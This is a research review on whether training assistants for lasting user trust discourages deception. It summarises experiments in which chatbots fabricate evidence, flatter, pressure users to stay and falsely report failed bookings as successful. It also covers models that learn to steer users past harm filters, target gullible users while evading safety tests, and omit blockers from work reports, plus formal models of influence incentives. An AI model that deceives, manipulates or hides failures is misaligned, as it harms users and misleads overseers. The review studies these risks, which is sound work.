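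Both groups came away trusting AI more. The difference between them was tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations (p = .028). It was the same size in the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o with 814 people, but was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .078). A pooled analysis of all four experiments also found a gap of 0.09, but in the sentence reporting it, the advantage goes to the model that argued against the theories. This is probably a mistake, since it contradicts the paper's abstract and the separate results. The safer conclusion is that lying did not reduce trust.

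Participants had little chance of spotting the lies. A typical conversation lasted about five minutes and contained roughly a dozen checkable claims about the theory. When the standard model argued for a theory, 23 per cent of its claims were plainly false, compared with 4.5 per cent when it argued against one. Yet participants rated it as about equally unbiased in both cases. They also thought it made stronger arguments, gave more new information and was more collaborative when it argued for the theory.

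Some of this result may reflect people's preference for talking to someone who takes their side. The participants had picked theories they half believed, which one model encouraged and the other contradicted. The experiments can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of deception, because the model that lied more also agreed more. The distinction makes little difference for training an assistant, since the misleading version earns at least as much trust either way.

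The researchers then told the deceived participants the truth, which often doesn't happen in daily life. Participants read that the AI might have used fabricated information, then had a second conversation in which a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this cut belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99 per cent after talking to the model, and ended at 10 per cent after the correction.

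Costello and colleagues measured belief again after the correction, but not trust, so nobody knows whether learning of the deception would have erased the AI's gains in trust. Participants believed a chatbot's corrections minutes after a chatbot had misled them, which suggests that their trust had not collapsed. But the researchers had vouched for the correction in a written notice.

The fourth experiment suggests why such beliefs might go uncorrected outside a laboratory. It used newer models and asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised private belief substantially, but none made people more willing to post in favour of the theory by a statistically significant amount. Costello and colleagues see this as good news, because caution about posting limits the spread of false claims.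 The same caution may also give friends fewer chances to notice the new belief and argue with it.

An observer with the whole record is in a very different position. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consultant working for a manager over 14 linked tasks for a start-up company, from analysing user research to planning the launch. One language model did the work, and a second supervised it, giving feedback after each attempt and updating a trust score between −1 and 1. The supervisor had the latest exchanges word for word, summaries of the earlier ones and copies of the documents produced. Random events, such as news that survey data had gone missing, added pressure. After the last task, a third model audited the full history for deception.

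The 11 models that did the work, all released in 2024 or 2025, differed widely in how often they deceived. The auditor flagged deception in 21 per cent of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek V3-0324. Trust fell as deception rose. DeepSeek's average trust score was below −0.75, while models that deceived less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored far higher.

This looks like the opposite of what happened with the conspiracy theories, but the supervisor could see much more. It could compare a new claim with last month's document, and in most cases the deception was outright fabrication. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include an identifier when citing documents. The model wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" but kept citing documents incorrectly. Because the supervisor had issued those warnings, it was well placed to see that this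 was false.

The auditor could find only deceptions that left a trace in the conversation, which is also where the supervisor was looking. The correlation therefore links trust to deception that a careful reader can detect. It also doesn't show that detection caused the loss of trust. A weaker model does worse work, which could lower trust by disappointing the supervisor and also gives the model more to cover up. Satisfaction with the work did fall along with trust. Settling this would require comparing the supervisor's trust after the deceptions it caught with its trust after those it missed.

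Xu and colleagues showed that detecting some deceptions requires remembering earlier turns. When the auditor read the whole history, it found 7.1 per cent more deception than when it judged each step right after the event that prompted it. The extra cases included omissions and misstatements that came several turns later. Most people don't reread months of conversations before deciding whether to keep using a chatbot.

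### Obvious and ordinary flattery

Researchers have tested both blatant and milder sycophancy on people, which helps show how its visibility affects trust. An early experiment found that sycophancy reduced trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants wrote down a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to agree with everything and never correct the user.

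Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions. Only 29 of the 50 with the flattering version did so. Carro also told half of each group the correct answer after every question, which comes close to testing the effect of detection. Among people with the flattering chatbot, trust measured by a questionnaire fell significantly in the half who learned the answers (p = 0.0016) and did not change significantly in the other half (p = 0.2609).

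That pattern would be expected if trust responds to detected deception, but with about 25 people in each half, the evidence is weak. One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't reliable. Seeing the answers affected what people did less than what they said. Sixteen of those who never saw the answers followed the flattering chatbot throughout, compared with 13 of those who did.

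The flattery was also hard to miss, since the chatbot endorsed every guess. Carro deliberately made it this extreme and names this as the study's main limitation. Sixteen participants followed the chatbot without ever seeing the correct answers, yet 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it kept agreeing with them. They may have followed it because they had nothing better to go on. A company that measured trust by whether users took its chatbot's advice would have counted all 16 as satisfied.

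Later work found the opposite effect with more ordinary flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a model that didn't flatter them. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, both to perform well and to act with integrity.

The type of question probably matters as much as the tone. People who ask when Napoleon died want the correct month, but someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may take agreement as a sign of good judgment.

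Users might still see through a flattering chatbot and turn away from it after longer use, but a three-week experiment found no sign of this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters, such as relationships and everyday habits, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. People normally prefer to take such questions to close friends and family. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood explained much of it, but greater certainty did not. Three weeks is short compared with the months over which a company might reward trust, but much longer than Carro's task, which took under half an hour.

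Trust can also fall when there is no deception to detect. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an assistant with an "objective" persona less than an ordinary one (average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26) and were less satisfied with it. The ordinary assistant had the highest average trust of all the versions tested, including two sycophantic ones. So users may penalize an assistant for seeming cold or contrary without rewarding it for extra praise. The penalty is the bigger problem for a company that rewards trust, because the prediction at the start of this section assumes that an honest assistant at least keeps the trust it has, and here frankness seems to have reduced it.

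### Manipulation that users notice

Companies that make companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, benefit from keeping people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps to see how they replied. Five of the apps replied manipulatively, in 37 per cent of cases on average. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

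Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or demanded an answer to a question. Others pleaded ("I exist solely for you, remember?") or described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. Gentler ones hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. Most of these replies are more manipulative than deceptive, but they make a good test because the user can read every word of them.

In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with one of these replies or a neutral farewell, and people could then leave or keep chatting. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved like this. The table combines results from both experiments. The pushback column covers only people who kept writing after the reply.

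| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Average time before leaving | Users who pushed back | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | – | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |
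| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger made people send more messages in response to all the manipulative replies. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others were blunter, writing "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?". Participants later discussed the chatbot on Reddit, where some called it clingy or possessive and one said it resembled an abusive former partner.

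A reward for minutes of use would therefore favour all five kinds of manipulation. A reward that also counted later departures would discourage the last three in the table, if people act on their stated intentions. Users resented being manipulated and said they would leave, which is the best evidence in these studies for the hope that long horizons discourage manipulation. The evidence is limited because the second experiment asked about a fictional app after a single exchange, and real users with months of attachment might tolerate more.

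The "one more thing" message kept people longest but didn't increase their intention to quit. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that its polite tone may hide the manipulation or soften the reaction to it. In the second case, users notice the manipulation but don't mind it enough to leave.

The data favour the second explanation, at least for people who are thinking about the question. Participants rated all five messages, including the curiosity message, as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Those who saw more manipulation in a message were also more inclined to quit, yet the curiosity message overall did no worse than the neutral one. A user in the middle of a chat, who isn't being asked about manipulation, would presumably notice less of it. In the live-chat experiment, users showed curiosity in every coded conversation that continued after this message, often with a reply such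 as "Sure what is it?".

Whether users can see the deception thus explains much of the disagreement between the studies, but they also have to care about what they see. Fabricated evidence in a five-minute chat did not reduce trust in the AI, whereas fabrications in a documented project were associated with a large loss of trust. Users resented a chatbot that begged them to stay, but were happy to hear more when it said it had "one more thing" to tell them. None of the experiments followed the same people for months while revealing a deception to some and concealing it from others, so how much visibility affects trust over a long relationship remains unknown.

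A company can use the difference without machine learning. In the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?*, De Freitas warned developers that some of these tactics could drive users away, damage the company's reputation or create legal liability. He urged them to think seriously about whether to keep using the tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that chose the second option and judged each tactic by whether it drove users away would drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing but keep the message that made people stay six times as long.

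## Which deceptions survive training on user feedback

A company can choose which manipulative tactics to keep, but reinforcement learning can make the same selection automatically, over thousands of conversations that nobody reads. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on user ratings to see which harmful behaviors would emerge, then tried to remove those behaviors and recorded what remained.

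The ratings came from *simulated users*, language models that play the user and give feedback. Williams and colleagues judged that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real people would be very costly, and possibly unethical for subjects such as drug abuse.

### Four tasks and a training loop

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It had already been through safety training and behaved acceptably in almost all the test conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of task.

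| Task | Opening situations | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a problem such as gambling | 76,800 | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 12,800 | Hearing that the booking had worked | To say so when it had failed |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | 25,600 | Conversations in which the user took the risk and enjoyed it | To play down the risk |
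| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot answered a new batch of conversation openings, and the simulated user rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and ignored the rest. They updated the chatbot on those two groups before the next round, and stopped training when the ratings levelled off.

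The updates used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for this kind of feedback. Many older methods need someone to compare two answers to the same question, but KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad. For each answer, let s be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed reference copy. Let z measure how far the model has drifted from that copy overall. Training then tries to increase

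σ(β(s − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up, and

σ(β(z − s)) for an answer with a thumbs-down,

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1 here, controls how steeply. Good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. Because σ flattens out at both ends, an answer whose probability has already moved a long way in the right direction has little further effect. The formula takes no account of why the user liked an answer. KTO also can't reward a trick until the model has produced it by chance.

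Chance was enough for harmful behaviour to appear within a few rounds, and the behaviour became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding discovery. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

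Some of this follows from the experimental design. In the overspending version of the therapy task, the researchers instructed the simulated user to want the chatbot to approve of its overspending. In the risky-advice task, taking the risk led to a pleasant experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't measure how often real people reward bad advice, but they do test whether training would teach a mostly well-behaved model to find and exploit such people, and whether the obvious remedies would prevent it.

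The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. Although training had never included written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Quite often it showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit. It rarely stated a harmful aim without appealing to the user's well-being. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so we can't tell from it whether the model meant to manipulate anyone.

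### The failed booking

The booking task is the clearest case of deception among the four because the chatbot has information that the user lacks. The therapy user, by contrast, can read all of the bad advice.

In one simulated conversation, a user asks for three tickets to *Hamilton* and gives the date and theatre. The chatbot sends a request to a booking tool, which returns a database error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The user sees neither the request nor the error. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and after training it typically claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user should book at all, or asked for more details as if there had been no error.

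Williams and colleagues also trained the original model with a filter, discarding conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. The filter had access to the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. With the filter, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking rather than invent bookings. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

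These results come from separate training runs, so no single model switched from lying to steering. Some steering also appeared without the filter, which means the filter didn't create it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a filter can still make steering the main habit. Suppose that early in training the chatbot holds 1,600 conversations about failed bookings. In 40 it claims success and gets a rating of 9, in 40 it steers the user away and gets a 7, and in the other 1,520 it admits the error and gets a 3. The top sixteenth, or 100 conversations, get a thumbs-up. These include all 40 lies, all 40 cases of steering and 20 honest answers. Lies and steering each make up 2.5 per cent of the conversations but 40 per cent of the thumbs-ups, so both become more common. Once a round contains 100 lies, they receive every thumbs-up, and training stops reinforcing steering.

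If a filter then removes 38 of the 40 lies but only 2 of the 40 diversions, the top sixteenth of the remaining conversations contains about 2 lies, 38 diversions and 57 honest answers. Lies get about 2 per cent of the thumbs-ups, less than their share of the original conversations, so they stop spreading. Diversions get 39 per cent and come to dominate. Even stopping the lies requires a good filter, because lying would still spread if 4 lies got through instead of 2.

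The diversion survives because it is harder to detect. A false booking contradicts an error message in the same transcript, whereas a good travel agent might ask a question about the weather. The question looks suspicious only to a reader who connects it with the error that the chatbot left out, and the filter often missed that connection. The user can't make it because the chatbot never mentioned the error. Someone with an invented booking will almost certainly find out by the date of the show, but someone who decides to stay at home is very unlikely to learn that anything went wrong.

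A reward for lasting trust would probably have much the same effect as the filter. A user turned away at the theatre would blame the assistant and might leave, and a reward measured over a long horizon would count that loss. Nobody would leave over a trip they chose not to take, and even users asked to rate the advice in hindsight, after seeing how it turned out, would find little to object to. This is an inference from the experiment, not a result, because each booking conversation lasted only two turns and no simulated user ever reached the theatre. Williams and colleagues do remark, however, that users would probably have discovered the false bookings eventually.

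A run with written reasoning shows an example of these diversions. A user planning a trip to Bali mentioned being worried about mischievous monkeys at the temples, and then the flight search failed. The model trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. One of the reasons it wrote down was that showing empathy could "help build trust".

### Other attempts to remove the harm

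Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline cases that passed the filter, and apparently generalized from them to more harmful ones.

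Adding standard safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that a lie detector's reliability partly determined whether a model trained with it became honest or evasive.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people would give a low rating to a therapy chatbot that encouraged their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixed population. Notes simulating the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations described some users as gullible or too dependent on it, and others as independent. Only the first group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Even when that group made up 2 per cent of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate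 advice.

The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even faster when they weren't described as gullible and differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. When nothing distinguished the two kinds of user at the start, the chatbot had to work out during the conversation who would reward bad advice. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with others. But half the users in these follow-up experiments were exploitable, so the results don't show that such faint clues would be enough if only 2 per cent were.

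Targeting makes a harmful habit less likely to be discovered, because the people who would object rarely see it. The habit may also have little effect on average ratings. If a company had 100 million users and encouragement raised the ratings given by two million of them (2 per cent) by four points, the overall average would rise by only 0.08.

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. Two tests measured sycophancy. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests an answer, and the other whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. A third test measured toxicity by having the model complete unfinished sentences. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every user was exploitable. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

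Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

A generic quiz doesn't include the personal details that trigger the bad advice. Inspecting conversations like those used in training is a better way to find obvious harm, but probably only the developer has them. Language models acting as judges also tended to miss the subtler behaviour in the booking and risky-advice tasks.

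### Raters who approved wrong answers

Around the same time, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reports an experiment with real people. They tested whether *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes a chatbot's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF trains the chatbot against a reward model, which is a learned copy of human preferences.

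Wen and colleagues gave 35 readers three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They gave ten students ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and let them run their own tests on it. For the passages, the researchers used one reward model built for the task and another based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

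| Training reward | Rise in overall approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models defended wrong answers about the passages with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent but failed the first test a student tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

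Many people cited this as evidence that ordinary training produces deception, but later work has weakened it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut off most of each passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the model in training received fewer than 500. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

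In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason in writing before answering, and gave both it and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore seem to explain why the original model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why it became misleading.

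The critics didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming experiment. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect in that experiment. It also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their conclusion. They argue that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that real raters with limited time can't check a long article either.

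A laboratory wouldn't knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer, so the size of the original effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. But users often do judge answers without the facts needed to check them. In the original experiment, the model was missing most of the passage and the judge had none of it, while in the corrected experiment both had the full passage. Neither experiment covers the case where an assistant has the facts and advises a user who doesn't, as in the booking task.

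Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users. The critique accepts that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and notes that this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback, as with the GPT-4o update.

### Longer conversations

The chatbots in these experiments were scored on one or two replies. A reward that covers more of the conversation might be harder to game, because a habit that looks fine once can become irritating with repetition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by training a chatbot as a counsellor, with another language model playing the patient. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored up to four of the counsellor's replies per conversation, and training maximized the average score.

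The reward model's scores kept rising throughout training, but scores on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, rose at first and then fell. Training on single replies had produced much the same pattern, with MindEval scores peaking at 3.69 and ending at 3.37. Training on longer conversations also produced some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice of two options. The reward model's input included the counsellor's earlier replies, and therefore the repetition, but quality still declined.

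In a single-reply experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits they had found. Quality still rose and then fell, and the chatbot developed mostly different habits. Something similar happened when the filter stopped the false bookings.

These habits are verbal tics rather than lies, and a real patient might well notice them. The result shows that scoring several replies doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing, but it provides little evidence about deception. When another language model looked for such habits during training and wrote penalties for them, MindEval scores stayed high. This method works only if the habit is visible in the transcripts, as the overuse of "Okay" was in the single-reply runs.

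Theoretical work suggests that long horizons encourage manipulation, so Williams and colleagues tried rewards covering up to ten steps. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

That explanation is plausible, but the null result still isn't evidence of danger. It isn't evidence that training on lasting trust would produce honesty either, because even a stable ten-step run would leave out most of what is supposed to discourage lying, such as a user finding out weeks later that a booking never existed. Nobody in these experiments trained an assistant on months of user trust, so the case that hidden deceptions would survive such training rests mainly on the calculation and the filter results.

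### Whether honesty is easier to learn

Even if a deceptive policy would earn the most reward, training might never find it. An honest assistant can tell every user what happened, while a successful deceiver has to judge what each user can check and who is likely to complain, and keep its story consistent. Assistants also train on mathematics and programming tasks where only a correct result earns a reward, and a habit of accuracy learned there could carry over to conversations with users.

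The corrected passage experiment offers some support. Once the model could find the right answer, training made it more accurate, and Chandna and colleagues doubt that a model would turn to tricks when being truthful brings such large gains. The therapy chatbot made mistakes when it had to identify exploitable users during the conversation, which also suggests that selective dishonesty takes some skill. A chatbot that gives bad advice to 20 per cent of the people who don't want it is likely to attract complaints.

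But the passage task rewarded accuracy. In the booking task, the honest answer was bad news, and getting better at answering questions would not have made the tool work. The argument is therefore strongest where honesty is already rewarded, and weaker where users prefer a false answer and can't check it.

The experiments with simulated users are also evidence against the idea that good habits carry over reliably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with mostly good behaviour from its earlier training and lost it within a few rounds. Dishonesty can also carry over to new tasks, since a chatbot trained only on the risky-advice task consistently lied about bookings when tested on them. These models were small by current standards. A more capable one might generalize honesty better, or it might be better at working out what each user can check.

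Some kinds of dishonesty are also simple. "Say what the user hopes to hear" is about as simple a rule as "report what happened", and leaving out an awkward fact is simpler than inventing a false one. If training does favour simple behaviour, it should produce fewer elaborate lies, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer omissions.

Omissions remain a problem in current models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section headed "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially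 reduce them.

Two tests are weak evidence of a trend, and they measured the models' behavior without identifying which part of training caused it. User feedback may have played no role, but it would be a poor way to correct the problem, because someone who receives a polished report and doesn't know that a file was missing has no reason to rate the report badly.

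## Slow changes in what users believe and want

Someone could later discover that a file is missing, but there may be nothing comparable to discover if an assistant gradually changes what a user believes or wants.

Suppose each conversation moves a user's opinion on some question by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the user has three conversations a week. If these shifts don't fade, the opinion moves 31 points in a year. But the user's answers might easily vary by 5 points from day to day, so comparing two consecutive weeks would reveal nothing unusual.

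To notice the change, the user would need a record of what they thought a year ago. Few people keep one, and memory is a poor substitute because the user's new views can affect what they remember. Even a diary wouldn't show how much of the change came from the assistant, since the user also read the news and talked to friends that year. Someone reviewing the transcripts could miss the assistant's influence too, because every message could be true and kind, and the only bias might be in which true things the assistant mentioned.

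Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the original request.

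### A model of users who change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next situation, and a single reward function that scores every step. Scoring every step with the same function is a problem here because the user's standards can change.

Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward MDP, or *DR-MDP*, which adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything about a person that affects how they rate the AI's behavior, such as their wants, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the user's cognitive state as well as the outside world. A user might then rate the same reply 8 in January and 3 in June.

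Someone now has to decide whose ratings count. A company that collects clicks, ratings or return visits has in effect chosen the user as they are at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. If r(θ, a) is the rating that a user in cognitive state θ gives to action a, and we leave out the outside world, the total is

r(θ₀, a₀) + r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + …

with as many terms as the horizon has steps. A reward for lasting trust has this form, because next year's return visits depend on what the user wants next year.

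To say that an AI influenced someone, we also need to know how that person would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the AI's policy with one that always does nothing, and say that it influences the user if the probabilities of the user's later cognitive states differ between the two. An *influence incentive* means that every policy that maximizes the reward influences the user. The definition doesn't require a plan to change anyone, so it also covers influence that is a side effect of maximizing the reward.

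### The conspiracy example

The simplest DR-MDP in the paper is about Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him one or do nothing. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing.

Natural Bob rates being shown conspiracies at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once convinced, he rates being shown more conspiracies at +100 and being left alone at −100. The system therefore receives −100 for the first exposure and +100 for each later one.

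| Horizon in steps | Total from showing conspiracies every time | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system does best by leaving Bob alone. With three or more, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way. If we use a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, influencing him is better whenever γ is above 0.55. At γ = 0.99, influencing him yields 9,800, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing.

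The reward also penalizes stopping. A system that has already convinced Bob would lose 100 in reward on the step in which it let him recover.

Asking Bob for one verdict at the end would make things worse. Once convinced, he would rate even a single exposure at +100, but he would give only 10 if left alone, so influencing him would be the best policy even with a horizon of one step. An annual subscription renewal comes close to this kind of reward, because the user decides whether to renew after a year with the assistant, which may have changed what they believe and want.

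These ratings are invented, and the result depends on them. For instance, if Bob still rated everything at −100 after being convinced, the system would gain nothing by convincing him.

### When a longer horizon makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result in their Theorem 1. It applies to a finite DR-MDP without chance events, in which the user has only two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence. In a situation that the AI can reach, a particular action permanently changes θ₀ to θ₁.

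Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The theorem assumes that there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the influence, and ε is a positive number. The maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the user. The condition means that the changed user must bring in more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged user could under any of these policies. If it holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

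In the proof, the AI may need several steps to reach the point where it can influence the user, and it may lose reward on the way. Those losses don't grow with the horizon, but the later gain does, so the gain exceeds the losses when the horizon is long enough.

Suppose a user normally brings in a reward of 1 a week. Changing what the user wants loses 10 in total, because the early nudges are annoying, but afterwards the user brings in 1.1 a week. The extra reward makes up for the loss after 100 weeks. A company would therefore train this behaviour away if it scored its assistant over one year, but reinforce it if it scored the assistant over three.

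The earlier argument for long horizons relied on lies putting future trust at risk. It reverses when the assistant slowly changes what a user believes or wants and the user welcomes the change. Their trust is then not at risk, and a longer horizon only gives the changed user more time to reward the assistant.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he can change back, but the sums in the table give the same result directly. The theorem would apply if he stayed convinced permanently, with a long-run average of 100 per step, compared with 10.

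The gain from influence also has to last. In another of the paper's examples, influence gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gives 1 every step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for 16 or more. A long enough horizon therefore removes the incentive for influence that the user tires of, such as clickbait.

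A company can end up optimizing over a long horizon without choosing to. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. Although this system appears to plan only one step ahead, it converges on the policy a long-horizon learner would find if the company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version and the predictions are accurate enough. A chatbot maker could get the same result by repeatedly picking replies for their predicted effect on next month's return visits.

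The theorem describes only the best policy, which training may fail to find. Even the ten-step runs by Williams and colleagues may have been too short for this kind of influence to increase reward.

### Changes that users endorse

A user whose wants have changed may notice the change, credit the assistant for it, and feel grateful. In the earlier formula, the chance that such a user withdraws trust is zero, however much they learn about what happened.

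This differs from ordinary deception, which leaves a false belief that evidence can correct. After Costello and colleagues' chatbot had talked people into conspiracy theories, a rebuttal made them much less confident in those theories. No such rebuttal exists for Alice, who may have no false beliefs about fast food but cares less about her health than she used to. Bob is a mixed case. He probably does believe false things, but he would now give a low rating to an assistant that stopped showing them to him.

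An AI can change what someone wants without telling them anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking video game in which a robot helps a human player, who comes to enjoy whichever task they do most. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys carrying onions collects more reward than one who enjoys carrying plates. The robot therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and fetches onions.

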